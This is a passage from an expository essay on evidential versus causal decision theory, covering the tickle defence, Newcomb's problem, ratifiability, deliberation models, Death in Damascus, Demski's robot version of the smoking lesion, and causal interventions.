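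The more closely people's acts follow their urges, the more self-knowledge the defence needs. Suppose an agent with the urge is only 99% sure of having it, and applies the table above to itself. If it abstains, it is equally likely to have had the urge and slipped or never to have had the urge. The probability of the lesion given abstaining is therefore 50%, so abstaining is worth −50, while smoking is still worth about −70. Under EDT, the agent should now abstain unless it is more than 99.8% sure of its urge. If people slipped 10% of the time, however, an agent that was 99% sure would smoke.

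A defender of EDT can object that this agent is misusing the table. If it abstains because of the calculation, its abstaining is neither a slip nor a sign that it lacks the urge, and it can know this. The objection seems right, but it requires the agent to know how it reasons as well as what it craves.

Huttegger has two replies to Lewis. One is that real agents may also fall short of CDT, which requires them to identify and weigh every relevant causal relationship. If we want to compare the theories as guides, we should compare the best version of each. The other is that an agent must have access to its beliefs and desires to use them in a calculation. He cites Stalnaker's remark that this access may be unconscious, so an agent can know what it believes without being able to say it.

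These replies justify studying ideal agents, but they don't remove the advantage Lewis claimed for CDT. In the lesion story, CDT recommends smoking to anyone who would enjoy it, however poorly they know themselves. EDT needs more information to reach the same answer, and an agent with no introspection would have to get it in some other way. Still, given Lewis's concession, the lesion story shows only that EDT can give bad advice to an agent that doesn't know what is motivating it, whereas it was meant to show that EDT gives absurd advice to a perfectly rational agent.

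### Whether the defence reaches Newcomb's problem

The lesion produces an inclination that the agent can notice before acting. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor forecasts the act itself, and the agent need not have any particular feeling when the box is full. Eells thought the defence still applied, because the predictor must base its forecast on something about the agent. If that something affects a rational choice only through beliefs and desires, an agent that knows its own beliefs and desires already has all the relevant evidence, and EDT recommends taking both boxes.

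This requires far more complete screening off than in the lesion case:

V(one box) − V(both) = 1,000,000 × [P(million | one box) − P(million | both)] − 1,000

EDT recommends taking both boxes only if the difference in the square brackets is less than 0.001, compared with a limit of 0.1 for smoking. Suppose that among agents with exactly the same beliefs and desires, the predictor is right 51% of the time, whichever act they choose. The difference is then 0.02, and the expected payoff from one-boxing is $19,000 higher. So the defence fails if the predictor knows slightly more about the agent than the agent does. Nozick's story doesn't rule out such a predictor, and a one-boxer can stipulate one.

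Huw Price and Arif Ahmed both give reasons for thinking that some cases of this kind survive. Price starts from Lewis's view of "inadmissible" evidence, which is evidence about a chance event's outcome that goes beyond its chance. He describes a class of problems, which he counts as Newcomb problems, where this view seems to support one-boxing although Lewis's decision theory supports two-boxing. He proposes to resolve the conflict by revising how we think about causation, and claims that this dissolves many apparent Newcomb problems and makes one-boxing uncontroversial in the rest. His proposal fits well with a limited tickle defence, though it is not one itself. On that limited defence, self-knowledge removes the correlation in the medical cases, and EDT keeps its usual answer wherever a correlation remains.

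Ahmed's example in *Causal Decision Theory is false* is harder for the defence to handle. Suzie must choose between two bets on a proposition P:

| | P is true | P is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | $10 | −$1 |
| Bet 2 | $1 | −$10 |

Suppose an agent can take either of two bets on P, the proposition that the state of the world yesterday caused her to take Bet 2 now. She believes that she is free to take either bet, and that whichever she takes, something in the past determined that she would take it. Bet 1 is better whether or not P is true, and she can't influence yesterday, so Ahmed believes that causal decision theory recommends Bet 1. But if she takes Bet 1, P is false and she loses $1, while if she takes Bet 2, P is true and she wins $1.

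The tickle defence doesn't work here because, whatever Suzie knows about her beliefs and desires, P is certain given Bet 2 and certainly false given Bet 1, as long as both bets remain possible. Newcomb's problem is very similar if the predictor foresees the agent's act however that act comes about.

Self-knowledge also has no bearing on evidence about other people. Sobel (1991), in *Non-dominance, third person and non-action newcomb problems, and metatickles*, argues that evidential and causal agents who attend to their metatickles would still hope for different things in some problems where someone else acts or nobody does. Suppose a mother who knows only the population's statistics wonders whether her grown son smokes. The news that he abstains is better by EDT's measure, although smoking would give him some pleasure and do him no harm. Sobel thinks this matters if a theory of choice should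 fit smoothly with a theory of what it is rational to want. This fit is especially important for EDT, since Jeffrey used the same formula to evaluate acts and tomorrow's weather.

### Jeffrey's ratifiability

Jeffrey's own version of the defence doesn't mention common causes. He wrote in 1981 that an agent acts on the beliefs and desires it has at the end of deliberation, which may differ from those it had at the start. In the 1983 edition of *The Logic of Decision* he turned this into a test called ratifiability. An act is ratifiable if it is still the best act to perform, supposing the agent has decided on it.

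The test depends on a distinction between deciding on an act and performing it. For each alternative B, the agent calculates

V(B | decided on A) = Σ P(S | B & decided on A) · u(B & S)

An act is ratifiable if no alternative has a higher value. Suppose the predictor in Newcomb's problem forecasts decisions with 99% accuracy but cannot foresee last-minute slips.

| | Takes one box | Takes both |
|---|---|---|
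| Has decided on one box | $990,000 | $991,000 |
| Has decided on both | $10,000 | $11,000 |

In Newcomb's problem, an agent that has decided to take one box would do better to take both, so only two-boxing is ratifiable. In the lesion story, smoking is the only ratifiable act for people who would enjoy it, as long as the act gives no evidence about the lesion beyond what the decision already gives.

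The test gives CDT's answer by evidential means, because once the agent supposes that it has made a particular decision, the probability of the million is the same for both acts, as in CDT's formula. This holds only if the predictor forecasts decisions and not acts. If it also foresees slips, an agent that decides on one box and then takes both will probably find the opaque box empty. Taking one box is then worth $990,000 and taking both $11,000, whatever the agent has decided, so one-boxing is the only ratifiable act. Jeffrey reports in a note to *Decision* that his criterion "proved to break down in certain cases", and that he later recast it in terms of how an agent's probabilities change during deliberation.

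Jeffrey's example is a smoker who believes Fisher's hypothesis and gives himself a 30% chance of having the bad gene. People with the bad gene continue smoking with probability 0.9 and get cancer with probability 0.2. For everyone else, the probabilities are 0.5 and 0.01. On Jeffrey's utilities, quitting is initially better than continuing by 1.8. Continuing would be better by 4.2 if the smoker became sure that he had the bad gene, and by 4.96 if he became sure that he had the good one. But the information that changes his preference is about his gene, and he can't get it merely by making up his mind. Jeffrey therefore calls the example a "quasi-decision problem". Eells's agent needs to discover only its own beliefs and desires, which deliberation could more plausibly achieve.

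### Deliberation as a process

Neither Eells's original argument nor the ratifiability test describes how an agent gets from its initial beliefs to its final ones. Brian Skyrms supplied a model of this in the 1980s. The agent assigns a probability to each act it might choose, although some philosophers deny that it can. If it leans towards one box, it becomes more confident that the million is there. It then recalculates the V of each act, raises the probability of whichever act now has the higher V, lowers the probability of the other, and repeats the process.

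If the predictor's accuracy given each act never changed, the agent would become increasingly confident that it would take one box. Skyrms instead followed Eells and Jeffrey in supposing that the correlation weakens as the agent learns what it is inclined to do. In his model, the difference between P(million | one box) and P(million | both) shrinks to zero as the agent becomes certain which act it will choose.

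Jeffrey's *Decision* illustrates this with an agent and a predictor who each draw a ticket from the same urn. The tickets are marked "1" or "2", for the number of boxes, in an unknown proportion. At first every proportion is equally likely, so the agent's draw is strong evidence about the predictor's. The probability that the predictor drew a "1" is 2/3 if the agent draws a "1" and 1/3 if it draws a "2". As the agent becomes surer of the proportion, its draw becomes weaker evidence. The difference between the two probabilities is 1/(t + 3), where t measures how far deliberation has gone. Once t passes 997, the difference is below 0.001 and two-boxing has the higher value. Jeffrey measures t in thousandths of a minute, so his agent comes to prefer both boxes after about a minute's thought.

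With these figures, Skyrms's model has a difficulty, because an undecided agent never becomes certain of what it will do. It begins with a difference of 1/3, so it moves towards one box. At t = 997 it gives two-boxing a probability of 1/999, and the acts have equal value. If it became any surer of one-boxing, two-boxing would have the higher value and the agent would move back. So it remains 99.9% sure that it will take one box. Skyrms described such an agent as "never free of those nagging Eellsian doubts". It would settle on two boxes only if it had started out almost certain of taking them.

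Eells responded in 1984 by adding an urgency to act, which makes an agent avoid indecision late in deliberation. Huttegger objects that urgency is not one of the preferences and beliefs that EDT works with, so this amounts to a new theory. He also says it is unclear why urgency should lead the agent to take two boxes instead of one.

Huttegger's own solution keeps Skyrms's rule for the acts but changes how the correlation fades. Skyrms made it fade only as the agent became certain of an act, but an agent can be undecided and still know a lot about its own mind. In Huttegger's model, P(million | one box) and P(million | both) move towards each other throughout deliberation, whichever act the agent is leaning towards, and once they are equal they stay equal. An agent that starts with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 may lean towards one box for a while. But the difference keeps shrinking even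 when the acts are tied, and once it is below 0.001 the agent starts to lean towards taking both boxes and eventually becomes certain that it will.

This shows that EDT and CDT can agree on Newcomb's problem without an arbitrary deadline, but it assumes that the correlation fades, which a one-boxer disputes. Huttegger accepts that it need not fade completely. He sees nothing irrational in an agent believing that hidden factors influence its choice and that the predictor knows about them. Such an agent may end up taking one box. He says that it doesn't regard itself as acting with "integrity", meaning that it doesn't think its choice depends only on its beliefs, utilities and the decision rule it endorses.

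Huttegger compares his view with Frank Ramsey's thesis, which Price and Ahmed both discuss, that a present choice is never evidence about the past for the person making it. His own claim covers only agents who act with integrity, which he considers the most natural setting for decision theory. One-boxers may find that unpersuasive, because integrity doesn't make two-boxing more profitable. If the predictor foresees how these agents' deliberations end, each agent leaves with $1,000.

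### Death in Damascus

Newcomb's problem has a dominant act, which makes it easier for evidential and causal agents to agree. Sobel argues that even ideal agents of the two kinds would choose differently in some problems without a dominant act. Khan tests Huttegger's model on a well-known problem of this kind, Death in Damascus, which Gibbard and Harper introduced. Tereza meets Death in Damascus and learns that he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or flee to Aleppo. Death's appointment book already names a city, and he is very good at predicting where she will be. In Khan's version, survival is worth 10 and fleeing subtracts 1.

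| | Death in Damascus | Death in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stays | 0 | 10 |
| Flees | 9 | −1 |

If Death is right 99% of the time, staying has a V of 0.1 and fleeing has a V of −0.9, so under EDT she should stay and save the fare. Under CDT, staying is better if her probability that Death is in Aleppo is above 0.45, and fleeing is better if it is below. But the more confident she is that she will stay, the more likely it is that Death is in Damascus, and then she should flee. If she leans towards fleeing, Death is more likely to be in Aleppo, and then she should stay, so neither act is ratifiable.

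Some causal theorists, including James Joyce and Frank Arntzenius, hold that she should deliberate until the two acts have equal value. Khan says she would then have a 0.474 probability of fleeing. With these payoffs and a 99% reliable Death, the correct figure is about 0.449, which gives Death a 0.45 probability of being in Aleppo. Khan's main argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

To see what Huttegger's model implies, write x for P(Death in Aleppo | stay) and y for P(Death in Aleppo | flee). Then V(stay) is 10x and V(flee) is 9 − 10y, so the acts have equal value when

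x + y = 0.9

Khan represents the agent's state as a point in a cube whose three dimensions are x, y and the probability of fleeing. The points where the acts have equal value form a "plane of indifference". The agent moves towards staying on one side of this plane and towards fleeing on the other. A second plane contains the points where x = y, at which her act is no longer evidence of where Death is. Deliberation as Huttegger describes it moves her towards this second plane.

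In Newcomb's problem, the two acts have equal value when P(million | one box) − P(million | both) = 0.001. The points that satisfy this equation form a plane parallel to the one where the two probabilities are equal and the correlation has disappeared. An agent that starts out favouring one box must therefore cross the first plane before it reaches the second, whatever route it takes. Khan confirms Huttegger's result for Newcomb's problem and proves it for any payoffs with the same structure.

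In Death in Damascus the two planes meet at right angles, so Tereza can reach independence without crossing the plane of indifference. Khan thinks it most plausible that x and y move towards each other by equal amounts, because both reflect Death's reliability and neither deserves more trust than the other. Tereza's x and y start at 0.01 and 0.99 and meet at 0.5. Their sum is always 1, which is above 0.9, so she becomes certain that she will stay. EDT gave the same answer before she deliberated, but Joyce's causal agent reaches a different one.

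Khan says that two conditions would have to hold for the agent to end up where Joyce's does. x and y must not take the shortest route towards each other, and they must become equal exactly when her probability of fleeing has the right value. Khan considers this agreement "forced" and concludes that the tickle approach has not reconciled the two theories in general.

Tereza's final beliefs are odd, however, because she is certain that she will stay, yet gives an excellent predictor only an even chance of having expected it. Huttegger's model of Newcomb's problem can avoid the corresponding oddity by adding an optional assumption that an agent certain of taking both boxes becomes certain that the million is absent. If Tereza's beliefs about Death similarly followed her changing inclination, even though the act itself gave her no further evidence, x and y would both fall as she became surer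 of staying. Their sum would drop below 0.9, and fleeing would start to look better. If her beliefs followed her inclination in line with Death's 99% accuracy, her deliberation could settle at a probability of fleeing of about 0.449, where Joyce's agent ends up. Khan's negative result therefore depends partly on Tereza ignoring Death's ability to predict her as she learns about her own inclination.

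## A repaired case: agents who do not know their own preferences

The tickle defence works for agents that know what they want. For that reason, the AI researcher Benya Fallenstein was uncomfortable with the smoking lesion as the case against EDT. An AI system would know its own utility function, and would behave correctly if it took this knowledge into account. So in a lesion case that EDT agents can actually face, the agents must lack this knowledge but still be able to calculate expected utilities. Demski tries to construct such a case in the later part of *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, whose title refers to the strongest version of an argument one doubts.

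Demski conjectured that EDT and CDT would agree if an agent could condition on everything that goes into its decision. Real agents often can't do this, so an EDT agent may avoid an act only because the act is a sign of some hidden input. CDT would correct this, since it ignores the correlations that would disappear if the agent could observe the input. Demski thought the original smoking lesion problem was too flawed to illustrate this, so he built a new example.

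### The robots and the hunter

Demski's agent is a robot with two modules. The epistemic module holds the robot's beliefs, which for a CDT robot include causal beliefs. The decision module combines those beliefs with the robot's utility function to compute the value of each act. The epistemic module can't access the utility function or observe the decision module. The robot therefore uses its preferences to evaluate acts, but its only beliefs about them are those it can infer from what it does. The tickle defence doesn't apply, because the robot has no urge that it could notice.

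Half the robots are smoke-lovers, which gain 10 from smoking. The other half lose 1 if they smoke, the cost of getting something to smoke. Every robot assigns −100 to its own destruction. A hunter has a list of the smoke-lovers' serial numbers and destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes, and no other robots. The robots know all this but have never seen the list, so they can't use their own serial numbers to work out which type they are.

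| | Hunter destroys it | Robot survives |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lover smokes | −90 | 10 |
| Smoke-lover abstains | −100 | 0 |
| Other robot smokes | −101 | −1 |
| Other robot abstains | −100 | 0 |

Half of these entries describe outcomes that never happen, since no smoke-lover survives and the hunter leaves the others alone. The decision module still uses those entries because the epistemic module has no information that rules out either type for the robot.

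### How often EDT robots smoke

Suppose that every robot follows EDT, but smokes at random with a small probability e, whatever it has calculated. Robots that dislike smoking smoke only at this rate. For a smoke-lover,

V(smoke) − V(abstain) = 10 − 100 × [P(smoke-lover | smoke) − P(smoke-lover | abstain)]

This is the formula from the lesion case, with being a smoke-lover in place of having the lesion. If smoke-lovers also smoked only at random, the difference in the square brackets would be 0. Smoking would then be better by 10, so they would start smoking on purpose. If all smoke-lovers smoked and nobody else did, the difference would be close to 1, smoking would be worse by about 90, and they would stop. They settle where the difference is 0.1 and the two acts have equal value.

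Let n be the proportion of robots that are smoke-lovers, and suppose smoke-lovers smoke k times as often as the others. Smoke-lovers then make up kn/(kn + 1 − n) of the smokers. Since nearly every robot abstains, they make up about n of the abstainers. So

kn/(kn + 1 − n) − n = 0.1

which gives

k = 1 + 1/(9n − 10n²)

A commenter on the post worked this out and checked it with a short simulation. When half the robots are smoke-lovers, k is 1.5. With a million robots and a random smoking rate of 0.1%:

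| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke-lovers | 750 | 499,250 |
| Others | 500 | 499,500 |

So 60% of smokers are smoke-lovers, compared with about 50% of abstainers. For a smoke-lover,

V(smoke) = 0.6 × (−90) + 0.4 × 10 = −50

V(abstain) = 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 0 = −50

For the other robots, smoking is worth −61 and abstaining −50, so they abstain. The figures are stable because abstaining would become better for smoke-lovers if they smoked more often than this, and smoking would become better if they smoked less often. Demski supposes that a little noise in the calculations leads a few smoke-lovers to smoke even though the two acts are worth the same to them.

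This formula holds only when n is below 0.9. Above that, a robot is already more than 90% likely to be a smoke-lover, so smoking at the random rate can't raise the probability by as much as 0.1. Smoke-lovers then smoke in large numbers, and practically every smoker is one of them, so smoking is worth −90. Abstaining is worth the same when smoke-lovers make up 90% of abstainers, which happens when each smoke-lover smokes with probability 10 − 9/n. If 95% of robots are smoke-lovers, about 53% of the smoke-lovers smoke.

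The example avoids Demski's objection to the original problem, because every robot follows EDT and has true beliefs about the statistics. The robot also has no reason to think it is an unusual smoker, since its epistemic module contains nothing that distinguishes it from the other robots.

Treating the options as decisions does not help either, though it did save EDT when the lesion only made people slip more often. Of the 750 smoke-lovers who smoke, about 500 do so at random and 250 on purpose, and no other robots smoke on purpose. A decision to smoke is therefore even worse news than smoking itself.

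Yet the hunter destroys every smoke-lover, whether or not it smokes. Smoke-lovers who abstain always end up with −100, and those who smoke always end up with −90. No type of robot averages −50 from either smoking or abstaining, though the robots compute that figure from accurate probabilities.

### CDT robots, and choosing a policy in advance

As in the lesion case, a CDT smoke-lover smokes, because smoking is better by 10 however likely the robot is to be on the hunter's list. A robot of the other type abstains, because smoking is worse for it by 1 either way. CDT smoke-lovers therefore do better than EDT ones by 10, and the hunter destroys the same number of each. Defenders of EDT who cite one-boxers' winnings can't easily dismiss this result.

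They might hope to avoid it by having the agent choose a policy, which is a plan that assigns an act to every observation it might make. Demski calls an agent "updateless" if it chooses its policy as soon as it exists and then sticks to it. This helps EDT in a problem called XOR blackmail. An honest predictor sends the agent a letter demanding $1,000, but only if either the agent's house has termites or the agent will pay, and not both. An EDT agent that has received the letter pays, because paying is then proof that there are no termites. But a policy of paying makes termites no less likely, so an EDT agent that chose its policy before any letter arrived would refuse to pay.

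The robots have no such earlier position from which to choose, because they receive no letter and a robot's utility function is in its decision module from the start. Demski writes that there is no "more-ignorant position" that would help.

A commenter suggested that a policy might be a program that can consult the robot's utility function, in which case both types could turn themselves into CDT agents. Demski replied that this has a drawback for robots that dislike smoking, because given only what their epistemic modules contain, the new program might smoke. They would prefer to write their dislike of smoking into the program, but doing so would be evidence of their preferences. The commenter accepted this. If only smoke-lovers want to switch to CDT, switching is evidence of being a smoke-lover, and under EDT that counts against switching just as it does against smoking.

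The robots would even be reluctant to learn which type they are. Suppose someone offers to tell them for a fee of 1. For a smoke-lover, asking is worth 9 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | ask), since it expects to smoke whatever it hears. For the other type, asking is worth −1 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | ask), so only smoke-lovers would ask on purpose. Asking is therefore evidence of being a smoke-lover, which is bad news, so most smoke-lovers decline.

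### The payoffs reversed

In a reply collected in *All of Johannes Treutlein's Comments + Replies*, Johannes Treutlein argued that this kind of ignorance produces a counterexample to CDT just as easily. In his version, the robots don't mind being destroyed. Smoking makes a smoke-lover happy but then terribly ill, so it is worth 10 if the hunter destroys the robot before it gets ill and −90 otherwise. For the other type, smoking is worth −100 either way. Abstaining is worth 0 to both types.

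Every smoke-lover would do well to smoke, because the hunter is certain to destroy it. But a CDT smoke-lover that gives itself a 50% chance of being on the list calculates

U(smoke) = 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−90) = −40

and abstains. An EDT smoke-lover reasons that no robot of the other type would ever have a reason to smoke. If it smokes, it is almost certainly a smoke-lover, so smoking is worth about 10 and it smokes. Demski called this an "excellent example".

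The repaired case is less decisive than it looks if we allow the random smoking that Demski's case includes. Suppose all the smoke-lovers currently abstain apart from random errors. Half of the smokers are then smoke-lovers, so an EDT smoke-lover values smoking at −40 and abstains too, which makes the pattern stable. An EDT smoke-lover prefers to smoke only if smoke-lovers already smoke more than nine times as often as the others. A population of EDT robots may therefore settle on either act, and in the worse outcome it does no better than CDT. The robots could avoid that outcome by conditioning on a decision to smoke, since only a smoke-lover would make one, but the same move makes matters worse in Demski's version.

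CDT has a more direct defence. In the comments on *Smoking Lesion Steelman*, a participant called Diffractor retold the reversed case as a story about a magical sword that guides good people to heroic deeds and afflicts evil people with extreme itchiness for life. Nobody knows for certain whether they are good or evil. A good person values taking the sword at 10 if they are good and −90 if they are evil, and leaving it at 0. If most people are evil, a good person who can't tell whether they are good seems right to leave the sword.

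With these numbers, CDT recommends taking the sword only if the person is more than 90% confident of being good. Diffractor accepts that a human might get a warm feeling from imagining the heroic deeds and conclude that they are a good person. But the feeling is extra information that the story doesn't include, and people who could observe only their own final decisions wouldn't have it.

The reply makes CDT's caution look reasonable and shows a difference between the two cases. In Demski's version, smoking is better for a smoke-lover whether or not it is on the list, so its ignorance doesn't matter to CDT. In the reversed version, the better act depends on what the robot doesn't know. A causal theorist can therefore say that CDT's advice in the reversed case is a sensible response to risk that happens to leave smoke-lovers 10 worse off, while EDT robots in the original case give up 10 to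 avoid a symptom. An evidential theorist will answer that the CDT robot had evidence available and ignored it.

### Whose utilities, and whose probabilities

Treutlein considers the robots' calculation inconsistent. A smoke-lover assigns some probability to being the other type, but then multiplies that probability by a smoke-lover's utility. In Demski's case, the smoke-lover assigns a utility of 10 to the possibility that it dislikes smoking and survives, although a robot of that type would get −1.

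An agent that really didn't know its preferences would match the two:

V(A) = P(smoke-lover | A) × V₁(A) + P(other | A) × V₂(A)

V₁ is the act's value for a smoke-lover and V₂ its value for the other type. Both types now perform the same calculation and reach the same decision, and any random errors are equally likely in both. The act is therefore no evidence of type, and EDT and CDT agree in both of the following cases. When half the robots are smoke-lovers, smoking is worth 0.5 × (−90) + 0.5 × (−1) = −45.5 in Demski's case and abstaining is worth −50, so every robot smokes. In the reversed case, smoking is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−100) = −45 and abstaining is worth 0, so every robot abstains.

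The diagnosis explains why the smoke-lovers' −50 matches nobody's results, but the consistent formula makes robots smoke even if they dislike smoking. Averaged over both types in Demski's case, robots using this formula get −45.5, while CDT robots using the inconsistent calculation get −45 because each type does what suits it. The consistent formula uses none of the information that a robot's utility function carries about its type, while the inconsistent calculation uses some.

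Demski looked for a rule that would make smoke-lovers smoke in both versions. He first suggested comparing each act with its alternative, using the probabilities the agent would have if it performed the act, and choosing the act with the larger "gain". In the original case, the gain from smoking is 10 and the gain from abstaining is −10. But Treutlein pointed out that in the reversed case the gain from abstaining is 90 − 100 × P(smoke-lover | abstain). This exceeds 10 whenever that probability is below 0.8, and at equilibrium that probability can't be above 0.5. So the rule recommends abstaining, and Demski conceded the point.

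His next proposal turned out to be Jeffrey's ratifiability test, with the acts compared by their causal expected utility. In the original case, a smoke-lover prefers smoking no matter which act it has chosen, so only smoking passes. In the reversed case both acts pass, so the test permits the better act but doesn't select it. A robot that has chosen to smoke is confident that it is a smoke-lover and still wants to smoke, while one that has chosen to abstain is too unsure of its type to switch.

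### A badly built agent

Somebody could build such a robot by having one program estimate the chance of destruction from population statistics and pass the estimate to another program that holds the utilities. Demski admits that "this is simply a bad agent design", but thinks it is a fair extrapolation from the AI systems of 2017 and a tolerable model of people's ignorance of their own values. Huttegger's reconciliation of EDT and CDT doesn't apply to the robots, because it assumes that agents learn about themselves as they deliberate.

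Less artificial examples are hard to find. One commenter on *Smoking Lesion Steelman* proposed an agent that can attempt a mission, gaining 100 if it succeeds and losing 1,000 if it fails. It gives itself a 50% chance of success, but it can give up 10 to run a computation that will revise the figure to 1% or 99%. Running the computation and then attempting the mission only if the figure is 99% has an expected value of 34.5, while attempting it straight away has an expected value of −450. The commenter argued that an EDT agent that usually ran the computation would treat attempting the mission as evidence that the figure was 99%, and so would skip the computation. Demski replied that EDT conditions on everything the agent knows, including that it hasn't yet run the computation. The commenter withdrew the example, but still thought it indicated how badly designed an agent must be for the two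 theories to recommend different actions.

Demski later offered a more human case, an absent-minded football fan who can't remember which team is their favourite. The fan would love to own their own team's mug and hate to own any other, but nearly always picks the right one on impulse. Under EDT, the fan should buy a mug, because picking it is good evidence that it is their team's. Under CDT, with several teams to choose from, each mug is more likely to be wrong than right, so the fan buys nothing. EDT does better in this case, and people do sometimes learn what they like by noticing what they reach for.

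In *CDT=EDT?*, the introduction to a series of posts, Demski says he came to reject all the arguments that had seemed to him to favour CDT, and began to argue that CDT and EDT coincide in the cases that matter most. His argument assumes that the agent knows how likely it is to choose each act, and that only its decision influences the act. In *A Rationality Condition for CDT Is That It Equal EDT (Part 2)* (2018), he says the hardest assumption to accept is that an agent controls its own randomising. A lesion that makes its carriers slip more often would violate this assumption.

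A single connection that gives the epistemic module access to the decision module's utility function repairs the robots. In the original case, a smoke-lover then knows that the hunter will destroy it, and it values smoking at −90 and abstaining at −100. In the reversed case the values are 10 and 0, so it smokes in both cases under either theory. Without the connection, CDT robots lose 10 in the reversed case and EDT robots lose 10 in the original. Lewis wanted decision theory to advise partly rational agents too, and Demski's case shows that EDT can advise such agents badly even when their statistics are accurate. But the robot as a whole has the information it needs, since it uses its love of smoking every time it calculates. If EDT is a standard for what an agent should do given all its information, the robot fails to meet it. The case counts against EDT only as a procedure for an agent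 whose beliefs leave out part of what drives its choice.

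## Whether a choice is an effect of its causes or an intervention from outside

An agent's choice has causes, whether or not the agent can see them. The smoking lesion problem includes one of these causes, the lesion, yet the agent also has to treat smoking as something it can decide. With causal diagrams, we can state exactly how EDT and CDT treat such a choice.

### How causal diagrams work

A causal diagram has a point for each variable, such as whether a person smokes, and an arrow from one variable to another if the first directly influences the second. The arrows may not form a loop. Each variable has a probability for each of its values, given the values of the variables with arrows into it. The smoking lesion needs three variables:

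Smoking ← Lesion → Cancer

There is no arrow from Smoking to Cancer because smoking is harmless in the story. We multiply the probabilities to find how common a combination is. For smokers who have the lesion and get cancer, this gives 0.5 × 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, which matches the 400 people in the original table.

When we learn that somebody smokes, we condition on that fact by ignoring everyone who doesn't smoke and leaving the arrows unchanged. Among smokers, the probability of cancer is 0.8, as before. Smoking is informative here because we can reason backwards along one arrow to the lesion and then forwards along the other to cancer.

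Now suppose that we make everybody smoke. What people do no longer depends on whether they have the lesion, so we delete the arrow into Smoking and leave the rest of the diagram as it was. There are now a thousand smokers, 500 of them with the lesion, and the probability of cancer is 0.5. The computer scientist Judea Pearl writes this probability as P(cancer | do(smoking)), and causal modellers call the operation an intervention. With the usual payoffs:

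| | Conditioning on the act | Cutting the arrow into it |
|---|---|---|
| Smoke | −70 | −40 |
| Abstain | −20 | −50 |

EDT evaluates an act by conditioning on it, while CDT first cuts the act off from its causes. The two calculations also require different data, as MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023) explain in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*. For EDT, it is enough to observe what similar agents do and get in the same problem. CDT would require assigning acts to those agents at random, as in a clinical trial. In Newcomb's problem, the predictor would also have to be unable to foresee the assignments.

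The story is uncomfortable because an agent that cuts the diagram's arrow from the lesion to its choice evaluates that choice while ignoring an influence that is part of the story. If the agent keeps the arrow, it treats its own choice as a symptom and may wonder what is left for it to decide.

This is not yet a contradiction, because an agent can believe that its act has causes without knowing which act they will produce. That ignorance is enough to leave both acts open from its point of view. The statistics also allow either act, since 100 carriers abstain and 100 non-carriers smoke.

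### One principle and a disagreement about facts

In *Conditioning and Intervening* (1994), Glymour and Meek argue that much of the dispute between EDT and CDT is misplaced, because it is about which event the agent should condition on. The agent could condition on the event that it smokes, or on an action that brings it about that it smokes. We can add this action to the causal diagram as a new variable with an arrow into Smoking. When the action occurs, it determines whether the agent smokes, and the lesion has no influence. The action is also independent of the lesion, so an agent that conditions on it gets the same probability of cancer for smoking and abstaining.

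Both camps could then accept Jeffrey's formula and disagree only about whether the agent's choice is an intervention, which is a question of fact. If this is right, the smoking lesion problem is underspecified, because the usual story leaves out that fact. Hitchcock's *Conditioning, intervening, and decision* (2016) extends the proposal that CDT should be understood in terms of interventions.

An agent might be unsure whether its choice is an intervention. Let q be its confidence that it is, and suppose it is equally likely to choose either act whether or not it is intervening. In the lesion story, the difference between the probability of cancer given smoking and given abstaining shrinks from 0.6 to 0.6 × (1 − q). Under Jeffrey's formula, smoking has the higher value if this difference is below 0.1, which requires q to be above 5/6, or about 83%. In Newcomb's problem, the corresponding difference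 is 0.98 × (1 − q), and two-boxing has the higher value only if that is below 0.001, so the agent would have to be about 99.9% confident that its choice was an intervention the predictor could not foresee. An agent that is 95% confident in both cases will therefore smoke and take one box, the combination that Yudkowsky and Soares expect to do best.

In *The causal psycho-logic of choice* (2006), the psychologists Steven Sloman and York Hagmayer argued that people think of their choices as interventions, and that an event brought about by an intervention is not evidence of its normal causes. Hagmayer and Sloman's *Decision Makers Conceive of Their Choices as Interventions* (2009) reported four experiments. In the first two, participants based their choices on the causal structure behind a scenario rather than on the statistical relation between acts and outcomes. In the other two, participants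 treated choices and interventions similarly. The paper also discusses cases in which people reason badly about what their choices cause, such as self-deception.

These results may help explain why smoking seems so obviously right in the lesion story. They are weaker evidence that it *is* right, because people with the lesion could be convinced that their choice is unrelated to the lesion and still smoke four times as often as everyone else.

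### CDT for agents whose acts have causes

If the dispute were only about whether choices are interventions, CDT would offer no distinctive advice to an agent that regards its acts as effects of ordinary causes. Many causal theorists would reject that conclusion. In *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions* (2017), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, who calls two-boxing clearly right in *Why would you do that?*, raises three problems for Glymour and Meek's proposal.

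There may be no interventions. An intervention, in the technical sense, requires a cause of the act that is independent of the other causes in the causal diagram. Suppose that in Newcomb's problem an agent's disposition fully determines how many boxes it takes, and the predictor is fallible only because it has imperfect evidence about that disposition. Then nothing independent of the disposition affects the choice, so there is no intervention, but the agent still has a decision to make. Almost nobody thinks robots have a will exempt from causes, yet people want decision theory to apply to them.

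Even if there are interventions, they may be the wrong kind for evaluating a choice. Random electrical fluctuations in an agent's muscles might occasionally make it take one box. These fluctuations satisfy the technical definition of an intervention, but it would be strange to evaluate one-boxing by supposing that one occurs, because the agent doesn't control them. The slips in the earlier versions of the lesion story have the same defect. They break the link between the decision and the act, but the agent doesn't make them on purpose.

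The third problem comes from the philosopher Reuben Stern, and Schwarz gives it numbers. Applied to smoking, it runs as follows. Suppose the agent thinks it equally likely that it belongs to either of two populations. In one, 90% of people smoke by intervention and 90% get cancer. In the other, both figures are 10%. Within each population, smoking has no bearing on cancer. But an agent that smokes thereby gets evidence that it belongs to the first population:

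P(cancer | intervenes to smoke) = 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

If everyone who doesn't smoke abstains by intervention, the probability of cancer given abstaining is 0.18. With the payoffs used so far, Jeffrey's formula gives smoking a value of −72 and abstaining a value of −18. It therefore ranks abstaining higher, even though the agent is certain that its act is an intervention and that smoking is harmless.

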